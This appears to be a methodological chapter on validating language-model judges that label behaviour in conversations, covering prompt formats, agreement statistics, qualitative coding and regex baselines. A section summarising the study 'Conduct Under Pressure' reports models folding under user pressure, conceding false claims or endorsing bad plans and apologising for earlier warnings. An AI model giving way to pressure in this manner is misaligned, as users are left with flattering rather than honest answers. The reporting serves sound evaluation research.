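The quoted passage makes the label easier to audit. A program can check that the words occur in Dana's reply, and a person can quickly see whether they support the label. When a researcher splits a construct into parts and tests them separately, Pita recommends such a quotation for each part. It also seems sensible to ask for the quotation before the label, because a model writes its answer in order, and a quotation that follows the label can only justify a choice the model has already made. Even a well-chosen quotation doesn't prove that those words determined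 the label.

### One question at a time, or a list?

Researchers can ask a judge about several constructs separately or give it the whole list at once. Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried both in *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* to identify 13 therapist behaviours, such as problem-solving and reflecting on emotions, and six client behaviours. Their single-behaviour prompt reads "Classify if the utterance contains {conversational behavior}. Answer in Yes or No", with a definition and examples. Their list prompt reads "What are all possible conversational behaviors of this utterance".

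Chiu and colleagues measured performance with F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision (the share of the judge's positive labels that are correct). The best prompts, which used both definitions and examples, averaged 0.58 across the therapist behaviours and 0.77 across the client behaviours, compared with 0.14 and 0.26 for random labels. Two of the researchers had labelled 374 utterances, and the scores are averages over five random splits that each kept 40% of the utterances for testing. These results come from GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old models.

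Research on moral foundations theory seems to give stronger evidence that the format matters. The theory holds that people's moral judgements rest on a few basic concerns, such as care for those who suffer and respect for legitimate authority. Rathje and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo rate 16,123 Reddit comments, using a separate yes-or-no question for each foundation that included its definition. According to Pita, GPT-4 found only about 15% of the comments that human coders had marked as authority, and GPT-4 Turbo found about 5%. Accuracy was at least 0.899 for every foundation, but mainly because most comments expressed none of them.

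*Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025) puts all the foundations into one prompt. Pita reports that GPT-4 then marked far too many comments as authority, with a precision of 0.13 to 0.19. The best model's F1 for authority was 0.25, while the best human annotator reached 0.67 against the other annotators, so people could apply the category much more consistently than the model.

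The original papers don't fully support Pita's claim that rewording the prompt alone reversed the result. Bulla and colleagues used the same collection of comments but kept only 5,594 of them. They dropped comments on French politics, comments that only one person had labelled, and comments whose annotators were unsure. They also merged two of the foundations. Their prompt asked for a yes or no on each foundation, so it was closer to several questions in one message than to an open menu. Low sensitivity in one study and low precision in the other are also compatible, since a judge can miss most true cases and still raise many false alarms.

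*Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research* (Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues, 2024) provides a cleaner comparison, because the prompt changed while the texts stayed the same. By Pita's account, the model marked authority 96% more often than people did, and 38% less often than people once the prompt included worked examples. Changing the prompt can therefore reverse the direction of the error, though this result concerns examples, not lists. Ratings of care stayed fairly stable across all three studies, which suggests that the prompt matters most for constructs that are hard for the model to rate.

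These figures all come from older models. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska evaluated Claude Sonnet 4 and other newer models on moral values in more than 100,000 texts. They used a statistical model of how annotators disagree instead of a single correct label. That design would also suit a new comparison of the two formats. Until someone runs one, separate questions seem the safer default for a single construct such as doubt. A list takes less computation, and may help when the aim is to distinguish doubt from close neighbours such as complaint.

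### Versions, repeated samples and unusable answers

A product name such as "GPT-4" can cover several models, so researchers should record the exact version. Newer models can agree less with human ratings. On English tweets, Rathje and colleagues found that F1 for sentiment fell from 0.685 with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.633 with GPT-4 and 0.615 with GPT-4 Turbo, apparently because the newer models more often read neutral tweets as positive or negative. Researchers who switched models halfway through a study could mistake the resulting shift in ratings for a change in the tweets.

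Sampling settings matter less if the judge rates consistently. Rathje and colleagues ran GPT-4 Turbo twice, a day apart, on tweets in eight African languages, and the two runs agreed with kappas between 0.93 and 0.99. Repeated samples also can't correct an error the judge makes every time. Zhou and colleagues took majority votes over three and five answers and found almost no gain in accuracy.

Some answers will be unusable. Usually a few lack a label or quote words that don't occur in the utterance, but one role-play model that Zhou and colleagues tried could not follow the answer format at all, so they left it out. The program can repeat the request once and, if that fails, record the rating as missing, but it should not record a no. If a judge tends to refuse when clients are angry, counting refusals as noes would make angry clients look less doubtful than they are. For the same reason,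 researchers should report the number of missing ratings for each group they compare.

### A judge of human-like behaviour

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* measures how often assistants behave in 14 ways that may lead users to see them as human, such as claiming emotions or a personal history. A model playing a user held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four assistants, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 4,800 messages per assistant. The conversations covered friendship, life coaching, careers and everyday planning. First-person pronouns could simply be counted, and judges rated the other 13 behaviours one at a time.

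The prompt tells the judge to act as a critic and gives it a definition of each behaviour adapted from dictionaries, such as "personal relationships" covering family, friendships and romance. For most behaviours, the judge decides whether the assistant claims to have the trait. For relationship-building behaviours such as empathy, it decides whether the assistant shows the behaviour towards the user. The judge must take the message at face value and infer nothing beyond what it explicitly states. This rule suits claims about a childhood, but a judge rating Dana's doubt would miss the drawer full of plans. The judge answers with a short explanation, a semicolon and a yes or no.

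The prompt contains only examples of messages that do not show the behaviour. In pilot tests, adding positive examples produced more false positives.

For each assistant, three models from different companies each rated 4,800 messages three times for each of 13 behaviours, giving 561,600 ratings. The most common of a model's three answers became its rating, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two of the three models rated it present. Each model nearly always gave the same answer all three times, so the researchers suggest that sampling each model once would be enough.

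To check the judges, 37 paid raters labelled 924 exchanges, with three raters for each. The table shows four of the behaviours. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond chance, as kappa does, but works for more than two raters. The last column compares the combined verdict of the three models with the majority of the human raters.

| Behaviour | Agreement between people | Krippendorff's alpha | Judges' weighted precision |
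|---|---|---|---|
| Personal history | 87% | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Emotions | 71% | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Empathy | 56% | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Explicit reference to a relationship with the user | 96% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The researchers also picked one of the three human raters at random for each exchange. They compared the models with that rater, and the other two raters with each other. The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed among themselves, except that GPT-4 Turbo did worse on validation (affirming the user's feelings or opinions). Matching human agreement on empathy is a weak test, because the people agreed only 56% of the time on a yes-or-no question.

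Weighted precision can also mislead when a behaviour is rare. It averages the precision of the yes labels and the no labels, weighted by how often each is the correct label. Suppose 2 of 100 messages show a behaviour and a judge labels all 100 no. The no labels are 98% correct and carry 98% of the weight, so the judge scores about 0.96 even if the precision of the yes labels is counted as zero. A high score for a rare behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the judge can detect it, and the researchers don't report sensitivity.

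Using several models helped when one was much less precise than the others. On claims of sentience, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's weighted precision was 0.52, but the other two models had about 0.80 and the majority vote reached 0.81. Voting didn't help with empathy, where all three models scored between 0.60 and 0.64.

In a separate experiment, 1,101 people each talked with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. The judges found many more of these behaviours in the first version, and people rated it as more human-like (4.00 against 3.25 on a five-point scale). This is good evidence that the behaviours together affect how human an assistant seems. It is weaker evidence that any individual label is accurate, because a judge that missed half of all instances of empathy might still have told the two versions apart.

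### From labels to a conversation score

Let yₜ be the rating of turn t, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and let T be the number of the speaker's turns with a usable rating. The conversation score is the mean, as in the consistency score of Abdulhai and colleagues:

S = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T) / T

The formula also works for expression ratings and for ratings on a scale. To count only turns that offered an opportunity, let oₜ be 1 if the preceding message gave the speaker an occasion to show the construct and 0 if it didn't:

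S_opp = (o₁y₁ + o₂y₂ + … + o_T y_T) / (o₁ + o₂ + … + o_T)

Three of the counsellor's four messages, all but the question about her evenings, gave Dana an occasion to express doubt. If her third reply counts as doubt, her expression score is 2/4 = 0.50 over all turns and 2/3 ≈ 0.67 over the three opportunities. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.25 and 0.33. In a conversation this short, the rating of that one borderline reply changes the score more than the choice of formula does.

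The second formula does not count doubt that Dana expresses unprompted. Treating those turns as opportunities after the fact would add only successes and inflate the score. If a conversation has no opportunities, S_opp is undefined, and the program should report it as missing rather than as zero.

Combining conversations also requires choosing between averaging their scores and pooling their turns. If a client expresses doubt in 2 of 4 turns in one session and in 4 of 40 in another, the mean score is (0.50 + 0.10)/2 = 0.30, but the pooled share is 6/44 ≈ 0.14. The mean is better suited to questions about the typical session, and the pooled share to questions about the typical turn.

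An average also hides when behaviours appear. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, for nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the opening turn. An assistant that had shown one of these behaviours was also more likely to show others in its next message. Scoring each turn position separately would reveal such patterns. Because of these patterns, neighbouring ratings are not independent, so 4,800 messages from 960 conversations contain less information than 4,800 unrelated messages would.

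## How does a judge compare with human qualitative coding?

In qualitative coding, a researcher reads interviews, messages or transcripts and attaches short labels, called codes, to passages. Social scientists were doing this long before language models could. A language model judge that applies a definition and answers yes or no does one part of this work. People have usually done the other parts before the judge starts rating, and its ratings depend on how well they did them.

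### From first reading to frozen codebook

Coding can start without any categories. In open coding, a researcher reads closely and notes what seems to be happening. Dana's first reply might get the note "cites past failure", the third "sarcasm about earlier plans" and the fourth "expects quick results". In axial coding, the researcher groups the notes and decides which to merge, split or rename. Past failure and sarcasm might both go under doubt, or sarcasm might become its own code if other clients are sarcastic about other things. This produces a codebook, and once the researcher freezes its wording, every later label refers to the same definitions.

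Qualitative coding is inductive when the codes come from the data and deductive when coders apply codes they already have (Hila and Hauser, 2025, *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Deductive Qualitative Coding*). Many projects do both, building a codebook from some of the data and applying it to the rest. A construct prompt is in effect a very short codebook, so a judge codes deductively even if someone first found the construct by open coding.

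Human coders need training and a way to settle disputes. *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice, in which at least two trained coders label the same passages independently, measure their agreement and discuss the differences. If they still disagree, a third person often decides, which is called adjudication. The discussion can also reveal that two coders read a definition differently, in which case the codebook needs rewriting.

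A judge's prompt takes the place of a human coder's training. Hila and Hauser had ChatGPT sort summaries of US Supreme Court cases into 21 policy areas. They compared prompts that gave the area names alone, labelled examples, definitions, or a procedure that made ChatGPT link evidence in the summary to the criteria before choosing. The procedure worked best, with a kappa of 0.744 against the existing human labels.

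Models have generally been better at applying codebooks than at writing them, according to the review of earlier work in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (Marston, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026). It cites a study of medical education in which GPT-4o applied a human codebook with an average kappa of 0.71. When GPT-4 wrote its own codes, only 31% matched the human ones and 42% were not even reasonable alternatives.

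Marston and colleagues also tested 46 models on 150 synthetic interviews about unmet needs in a refugee camp. Several models were about as reliable as experienced human coders. But the models varied in how well they recognised needs expressed indirectly, which is how Dana expresses most of her doubt.

### Sixty models under pressure

*Conduct Under Pressure* (Parikh, 2026) measured several steps of the coding process separately. In each of several scenes, the study sent the same four user messages to 60 models from 13 companies. In one scene, a user who claims to teach maths insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and grows contemptuous. In another, the user wants a doctor's note for a sick day they did not take. Each transcript received one label for its trajectory, "held" if the model kept its position or "folded" if it gave way. It could also receive any of 17 codes for manner, such as "held and warned"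 or "folded and apologized".

Parikh open-coded 40 transcripts and grouped the resulting 97 codes into a first codebook. Six model coders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI applied it to every transcript, and Parikh compared their labels with the author's own to find definitions that could be read in two ways. Parikh then revised the codebook once and froze it. This revision retired one code, split another, renamed several and tightened the weakest definition. A further revision raised agreement among the models without improving their agreement with any human coder, so Parikh dropped it. This was sensible, because editing repeatedly until the models agree may produce definitions that human coders don't share.

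The six model coders had to quote the transcript for every code they applied, and a code counted if at least three of them marked it. In an earlier run, their copy of the codebook included notes on reliability, and the models avoided codes whose notes mentioned low agreement, so Parikh removed the notes.

For trajectory, Parikh labelled 198 transcripts that were not used as examples in the codebook. The six models agreed with these labels at kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 when they used the codebook, and 0.68 to 0.81 when they used an earlier set of marker rules. The models and transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the instructions. Parikh wrote both the codebook and the reference labels, so the agreement is good evidence that the codebook conveyed Parikh's idea of folding, but weaker evidence that other people would share that idea.

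In one scene, a user wants to leave nursing school in the last semester to run an online shop, and asks the model to be happy for them. Many models warned the user twice and then apologised for having done so. Under the codebook, this counts as folding, which helps explain why models folded in 83% of these conversations, but Parikh acknowledges that many readers will find the apology reasonable. Kappa measures only agreement between raters, so it cannot settle whether the apology should count as folding.

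The study's main finding depends little on the answer. More capable models folded less often, with a rank correlation of −0.64 on the three scenes used to build the codebook and −0.69 on six later ones. When Parikh counted only outright endorsements of a bad plan as folding in scenes like this one, the correlation was −0.67 on both sets. How the models responded varied more by company. Anthropic's models, for instance, held their position while naming the user's feelings in 77% of transcripts from the original scenes, against an average of 41%. The company differences remained when Parikh left out the coders from any one company, and simple string matching reproduced two of these differences.

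### Where the people disagreed

Manner was harder to code than trajectory. Parikh and two student assistants independently coded 50 new transcripts, after the students had spent about 45 minutes on a worked example. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.46 among the three people and 0.66 among the six models. The models agreed more with one another, but they may share habits that lead them to the same errors, and longer training might have raised agreement among the people.

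Agreement varies widely between codes, which the overall figures don't show. The table gives the kappa between each person's labels and the models' combined label. The last column uses Parikh's labels after adjudication.

| Code | Parikh | Student 1 | Student 2 | Parikh, adjudicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded and conceded | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Held and warned | 0.34 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
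| Held and cited itself | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Held and explained | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

All three people matched the models on concessions. None did on explanations, but the models marked only three transcripts for explanation, too few for a firm estimate. Results varied on warnings, where one student agreed with the models far more than the person who wrote the codebook did.

To adjudicate, Parikh reviewed the splits between human and model labels under one set of written rules, accepting 113 marks and ruling out 73. Alpha among the three sets of human labels rose to 0.79, and Parikh's own labels then matched the models' at 0.83. Both figures are partly circular. One person's rulings made all three sets more alike, and at least three models had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. (Four of the six models had passed a formal test of whether they could stand in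 for a human coder before adjudication, and none did afterwards.)

One student's coding provides a useful check, because the student never saw the models' marks and began only after Parikh had adjudicated the author's own labels. Adjudication raised agreement between Parikh and the student from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warning, the two codes to which it added the most labels. Parikh had probably missed real instances that the models caught, but this evidence supports the rulings on only two of the 17 codes.

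### Which steps still needed a person?

Parikh also tested whether models could have done the work that the author did by hand.

| Step | Who did it in the study | How models did when tested |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the behaviour and the position to hold | Parikh | Not tested |
| Open coding | Parikh | Three models' passages covered 90 of the 97 codes |
| Group codes into categories | Parikh | One run found 15 of the 17 manner categories, another all 17 |
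| Find out which codes are reliable | Three human coders | Models' predictions correlated at only 0.28 with observed agreement |
| Label every transcript | Six models | See above |
| Adjudicate | Parikh | Three models matched Parikh's rulings at 0.84 to 0.89 |

These models found categories much better than GPT-4 had in the medical education study, although the two studies scored matches differently. The run that found all 17 categories had received a one-sentence description of the study and proposed 34 categories in total, several of which later failed the reliability check. The models predicted reliability poorly, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because there were only 17 codes to rank and the three people's own patterns of agreement correlated at just 0.29 to 0.65. The models that reproduced the rulings had also served as coders. Even so, finding categories no longer seems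 to be the step that most needs a person. Someone still has to decide what is worth measuring and what each definition covers, and to label enough examples to check the result.

Parikh's labels apply to whole transcripts, so the kappas don't carry over to a judge that rates single utterances. If a judge wrongly finds a warning in 5% of replies that contain none, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly find one in 1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19% of four-reply transcripts without a warning. Conversely, if a model warns the user three times and the judge misses two of the warnings, the transcript label is still right, but two of the utterance ratings are wrong.

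### When an expert didn't know who had coded

Parikh used human labels as the standard, as most studies do. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested that practice on single messages. Three people with backgrounds in education and five models coded 2,560 messages from educators on an AI platform for schools. The codebook had 72 codes, such as "Grading" and "Unit Planning", and a message could receive several.

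Liu and colleagues measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of codes that both coders assigned by the number that at least one of them assigned. If one coder chooses Grading and Unit Planning and another chooses only Grading, the index is 1/2. The human coders had calibrated their coding over three rounds, and the average overlap between them was 0.52. The average overlap between human coders and models was 0.30, which would normally count as evidence that the models coded worse.

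An expert with a doctorate in education and experience teaching in schools then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them. The expert had taken no part in the coding. Of the 855 pairs, 555 contained one human set and one model set, and the expert clearly preferred one of the two in 515 of those. The expert chose the human set 265 times (51.5%) and the model's set 250 times (48.5%), a difference well within chance. This overall result depends on which models were included. Claude Opus 4.8 won 58.8% of its comparisons with people, while GPT-4o won 39.8% and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37.3%.

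The results for individual codes show that agreement between human coders can mislead. The human coders agreed fairly well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts, with an overlap of 0.48. But when only one of the two sets contained that code, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time if a model had applied it and 30% if a person had. Liu and colleagues infer that the human coders shared too narrow a reading of the code. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' different levels, the expert instead endorsed 86% of human uses and 27% of the models' uses. Codes on which people did much better tended to require inferring a teacher's unstated intent.

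With only one expert, these results can't show that the human coders were wrong, and Liu and colleagues say that another expert might have agreed with the coders. The expert also chose between whole sets of codes, so a code could get credit for others in its set, and the typical code had only about 18 contested pairs. The study does show that an independent expert can prefer a judge's codes even where they differ from those of trained coders. A low kappa between a judge and its reference labels is therefore a reason to read the disputed utterances before concluding that the judge is wrong.

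### Codes that seldom occur

Rare constructs cause a different problem. In *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied medical students questioning a simulated patient. Medical experts assigned the students' turns to 12 codes. Routine background questions made up 54.2% of the turns, and eight codes each made up less than 3%. The table shows the kappas with the experts' labels for GPT-4o, which received no labelled examples, and for a version of BERT that the researchers trained on labelled turns.

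| Code | Example | BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background | "Do you have any other discomfort?" | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Characteristics of a symptom | "What triggered your chest pain today?" | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Reasoning about the disease process | "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Repeated question | "Do you have shortness of breath?" | 0.00 | 0.13 |

The last two codes are rare, and the examples suggest why they are also difficult. A question about climbing stairs may test a theory about the patient's heart, but it looks like any other question about symptoms. A question about shortness of breath counts as a repetition only if the student has already asked it, so the words alone can't determine the code. BERT's training helped with common codes but not with repeated questions. When Li and colleagues gave the rare codes more weight in training, kappa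 rose above 0.60 for reasoning about the disease process, but several other codes stayed between 0.18 and 0.36.

Li and colleagues also had two models answer a separate yes-or-no question about each of the 12 codes for 500 turns. Kappa was below 0.20 for most rare codes, lower than when the models chose from a short list of rare codes with definitions and an example of each. About 60% of the answers were no. Li and colleagues read this as a possible bias towards no, but a bias towards yes seems more likely, because if each turn has one correct code, 11 of every 12 answers (about 92%) should be no.

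This result weakens the case for separate questions when a construct closely resembles others. A judge that sees only one definition may accept anything similar, because it doesn't have to choose between that definition and the alternatives. Dana's construct prompt, with its exclusions and extra labels, is a compromise. The models in this study, including GPT-4o, are much less capable than those of late 2026, so the kappas may be out of date.

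Raw agreement tends to hide such failures. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of persuasion in voice conversations, a judge and the primary researcher agreed on sycophancy in 94.7% of cases, but kappa was 0.64. The study treats the researcher's coding as an informed reference, not as the truth.

Li and colleagues then tried sending only the difficult turns to an expert. A trained model coded 500 new turns and flagged 44, either because its confidence was low or because it had assigned a rare code. GPT-4o suggested codes for these, and an expert made the final decisions in about 45 minutes. Overall kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.66, but stayed at 0.62 when GPT-4o made the final decisions without the expert. The biggest gain, from 0.55 to 0.75, was for vague questions, but there were only five of them. The expert never sees a rare type of utterance if the model gives it a common code with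 high confidence, so a researcher who uses a judge this way should also have someone read a random sample of the high-confidence codes.

### Do models benefit from discussion?

Since human coders discuss their disagreements, several researchers have had models do the same. Borchers and colleagues used six small open models to code transcripts of online maths tutoring with an eight-code codebook. Two copies of a model coded each passage independently and then discussed it, and a third decided if they still disagreed. Some copies had instructions to be assertive and others to be empathetic. Across 18 configurations and more than 77,000 coding decisions, a single model did at least as well as the group in most conditions. Discussion reliably improved accuracy for only one model on one code, at low temperatures.

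In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had two copies of GPT-4o mini code education dialogues, human rights cases, interview responses and medical abstracts. The copies debated each disagreement for up to three rounds, wrote new rules when they reached consensus, and then coded everything again. Kappa between the copies was always above 0.85. But their average F1 against the existing labels was 0.68, and scores for individual labels ranged from 0.31 to 0.89.

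After the debates, accuracy was higher for labels that the models had argued about at greater length and resolved less often. Kim and Mitchell suggest that arguing over borderline cases clarifies a code's limits, but they observed only a correlation. They also found that the models restated their positions and acknowledged each other's, but asked far fewer clarifying questions than people do and didn't draw on personal experience. A clarifying question such as "Would you still call it doubt if she starts the walks tonight?" can show that a definition is missing a rule. For now, model debates seem more useful for finding unclear definitions, which a person can then fix, than for producing better labels.

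### Is agreement the right aim?

Some qualitative researchers reject the idea that coders should agree. In *One size fits all?*, Braun and Clarke describe three approaches to thematic analysis, a family of methods for finding patterns of meaning in texts. In coding reliability approaches, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. Codebook approaches also use a structured set of codes, but usually don't treat agreement as a measure of quality. Reflexive thematic analysis, which Braun and Clarke developed, has no codebook. The researcher's interpretation draws on their own background and changes as they read.

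Braun and Clarke give the example of a study of foreign domestic helpers in Hong Kong. One of its researchers, Ho, had hired such helpers and had worked as a junior nurse, and used memories of both to think about what participants left unsaid. A researcher with a different background might have found different themes, and on this view neither would be wrong. Braun and Clarke therefore call attempts to demonstrate coding reliability in reflexive work "illogical, incoherent and ultimately meaningless".

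In *We Reject the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Reflexive Qualitative Research*, Jowsey, Braun and colleagues (2025) and the letter's other supporters, 419 researchers in all, hold that reflexive analysis requires a human with a position and a point of view. They also object to using generative AI for this work on grounds of social and environmental justice.

The best reply is that rating utterances against a fixed instruction is a narrower task. A researcher checking whether Dana's model expressed doubt isn't looking for new themes. The same definition has to apply to every utterance, so a disagreement between raters is a problem to investigate. A distinction in Braun and Clarke's *Supporting best practice in reflexive thematic analysis reporting in Palliative Medicine* (2024) supports this reply. The paper places fixed codes, independent coders and agreement statistics in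 a "scientifically descriptive" tradition, separate from their own "artfully interpretative" one. A judge belongs to the descriptive tradition, where agreement is an accepted measure of quality. The reply doesn't address the environmental objection, which applies to any use of these models.

Other qualitative researchers think the letter goes too far even for interpretive work. Friese, Nguyen-Trung and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Binary Positions* that rejecting the technology outright could cut qualitative research off from new methods. Greenhalgh, in *Reflexive Qualitative Research and Generative AI*, shares many of the letter's concerns but distinguishes analysis led by AI from practices led by people.

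Part of the interpretive objection still applies to judges. The definition of doubt came from someone's interpretation, and applying a frozen definition won't show that it misses something important. Dana's polite answers may express resignation more than doubt, and even a reliable judge that looks only for doubt will rate them SILENT. Before freezing the codebook, Parikh collected passages that no code had captured. A similar check for a judge is to have someone read a sample of the utterances it rated SILENT, without looking at the construct prompt, and write down what is going on in them.

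## When is rule-based pattern matching enough?

Rule-based pattern matching is an alternative to both reading every utterance and using a language model. Researchers have long written lists of words or patterns and had a program search for them. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer every time and can show which words triggered a match. It works best for constructs that have their own vocabulary, which doubt often lacks.

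### A pattern for doubt

The simplest rule is a keyword. In *Neural Recall Network* (2022), Cai, Marquart and Shaffer give the example of a code for education that applies to any text containing "teach", including in "teacher" and "teaching". A regular expression, or regex, describes more complicated patterns. A vertical bar means "or", so `teach|student|school` matches a text with any of the three. A full stop stands for any character and a star lets it repeat, so `walk.*help` matches "walk" followed at any distance by "help". `\b` marks the edge of a word.

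A first regex for Dana's doubt might be:

`\b(doubt|no better|never work|won't (help|work))`

The table tries it on two of her replies and four other things she might say.

| Utterance | Dana's own doubt? | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| "I walked every night last spring and slept no better." | Yes | Yes |
| "I doubt a walk will help." | Yes | Yes |
| "I walked every night last spring and still lay awake." | Yes | No |
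| "Sure, write it down. I've got a drawer full of those." | Borderline | No |
| "I don't doubt that a walk will help." | No | Yes |
| "My sister thinks these plans never work." | No | Yes |

If Dana says she "slept no better" after her walks, the pattern counts this as doubt, but it doesn't if she says she "still lay awake". The pattern contains "no better" only because whoever wrote it had read her reply. It also wrongly detects doubt in Dana when she denies having any or describes her sister's.

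A researcher can add exceptions, but these can be too narrow or too broad. If the program ignores "don't doubt", it still wrongly matches "I don't really doubt it". If it also ignores "no doubt", it misses "No doubt this one will end up in the drawer too."

### Scoring a text by counting words

A scored dictionary uses word lists to give a text numerical scores. The best known in psychology is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which counts how many words in a text belong to categories such as negative emotion. *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC* (2026), which applied it to language related to depression, points out that such counts can't account for context, which words a negation applies to, or the structure of turns. Short texts can also leave many categories at zero. In one collection, where the median transcript had only 68 tokens (words or pieces of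 words), 43% of the categories were zero for the average participant, and a single utterance is usually even shorter than those transcripts.

Counts can be more useful when the construct concerns grammar. Abdou, Sahi and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Estimate Clinically Relevant Psychological Constructs*, studied psychological distance, which means viewing a bad situation as separate from oneself. An earlier method used LIWC to measure two parts of it and averaged them:

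Distance in time = (past + future verbs) / (past + future + present verbs)

Social distance = (pronouns other than "I", "me" and the like) / (all pronouns)

In "I walked every night last spring and slept no better", both verbs are in the past tense and the only pronoun is "I". The sentence scores 1 for verbs and 0 for pronouns, for an average of 0.5. Messages without verbs (7.1% of the data) or without pronouns (9.4%) get no score.

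Abdou and colleagues compared this word-counting method with a judge on text messages from 3,727 clients of an online therapy service. The judge, an open model called Llama 3.1, received a definition of psychological distance and rated each message on a five-point scale. Its ratings tracked clients' symptoms of depression and anxiety better than the word counts did. It could also rate whether a therapist's message encouraged the client to take a distanced view, which pronouns and tenses can't distinguish from the therapist writing in a distanced way.

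This comparison used the same messages for both methods, but it favored LIWC by leaving out every message that LIWC couldn't score. The ratings were also averages over roughly three weeks, so a closer relation to symptoms doesn't show how often either method was right about a single message.

### nCoder and the patterns nobody thought of

nCoder, a free online tool, helps researchers improve their regex lists. The researcher enters a first list, then rates by hand some texts that nCoder selects. Where the list's results differ from the hand ratings, the researcher can change either the list or the rating. The researcher repeats this until agreement is high enough.

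Cai and colleagues explain why this procedure corrects false alarms more easily than misses. Suppose a list marks 1,000 of 10,000 texts as positive, but 500 of those are wrong, and it misses another 500. Half of the marked texts are errors, so the researcher soon finds some. But the misses are among the 9,000 unmarked texts, where only one in 18 is an error. Researchers therefore tend to end up with lists that have high precision and low sensitivity, especially for rare constructs.

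With enough work on a suitable construct, though, a list can do very well. Cai and colleagues used 50,818 chat messages from students designing a filter for kidney dialysis, for which earlier researchers had built lists for six codes. The list for mentions of materials and manufacturing methods included "surfactant", "polysulfone" and "carbon nanotube", and its kappas with two human raters were 1.00 and 0.96. For collaboration, which has no technical vocabulary, the kappas were 0.87 and 0.76, but the kappa between the two raters was also only 0.76. The list for design decisions needed more than fifty patterns, some of which, such as "Im trying that one", seem to come from particular students' messages.

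### From nCoder to ChatGPT

In 2023 Zambrano, Liu and colleagues compared nCoder with GPT-4 in *From nCoder to ChatGPT*. The texts were speeches and press releases by leaders of seven countries in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, so the results may not carry over to conversation. Human coders had assigned seven codes, such as "Economic Positive" and "Social Negative". The researchers used 100 lines to refine both the regex lists and the definitions in GPT-4's prompt, then tested both methods on 100 new lines. These are the averages over the seven codes:

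| | nCoder | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa, lines used for refinement | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Kappa, new lines | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Precision, new lines | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Sensitivity, new lines | 0.60 | 0.80 |

On new lines, agreement with people fell much more for the regex lists than for GPT-4, as one would expect if the lists had been fitted to the wording of the old lines. The lists still agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4 did. When a line contained "vaccines" or "hospitals", a medical code was usually right, but the lists missed institutions and devices that nobody had included. GPT-4 recognised more of these but also applied codes too freely.

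Results differed widely between codes, which the averages don't show. GPT-4 did better on "Economic Positive", which covered commerce and trade, with a kappa of 0.83 compared with 0.64. On "Social Negative", it did worse, with 0.20 compared with 0.67. That code's definition included xenophobia, lockdowns and closed schools, and GPT-4 applied it to much of what leaders said about the health crisis.

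Some of those disagreements arose because the human coders departed from the codebook. GPT-4 marked a line announcing a 21-day lockdown as "Social Negative", as the written definition required, but the coders had marked it "Political Positive". Regexes fitted to human labels can reproduce such departures, which raises their kappa without making them better measures of the construct. The study's GPT-4 results are mainly of historical interest, since the model is now old and coded 25 lines at a time, but its account of how the regex lists fail doesn't depend on the model.

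### Instructions that a program can verify

The same question arises when researchers test whether a model follows instructions. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used test, IFEval, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. They considered human evaluation slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and did not want the results to depend on a judge's accuracy. An instruction such as "write with a funny tone" also has no clear standard for success. They therefore limited the test to 25 types of instruction that a simple program can check, including word limits, required or forbidden keywords, and a ban on commas. Each of the test's 541 prompts contains one or more of these instructions.

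Even such checks can go wrong. If a model has to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" and puts the sentence in bold, the formatting symbols defeat an exact match. IFEval therefore reports a strict score and a loose one. The loose check runs on eight versions of a response r, made by leaving it alone or by removing bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these:

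loose(r) = 1 if strict(t(r)) = 1 for at least one of the eight versions t(r), and 0 otherwise

The loose score accepts a postscript in bold, but it can also accept a response that broke a word limit, because removing a line makes the response shorter. GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the instructions by the strict score and 85.4% by the loose one, so the choice of matching rule made little difference for these instructions.

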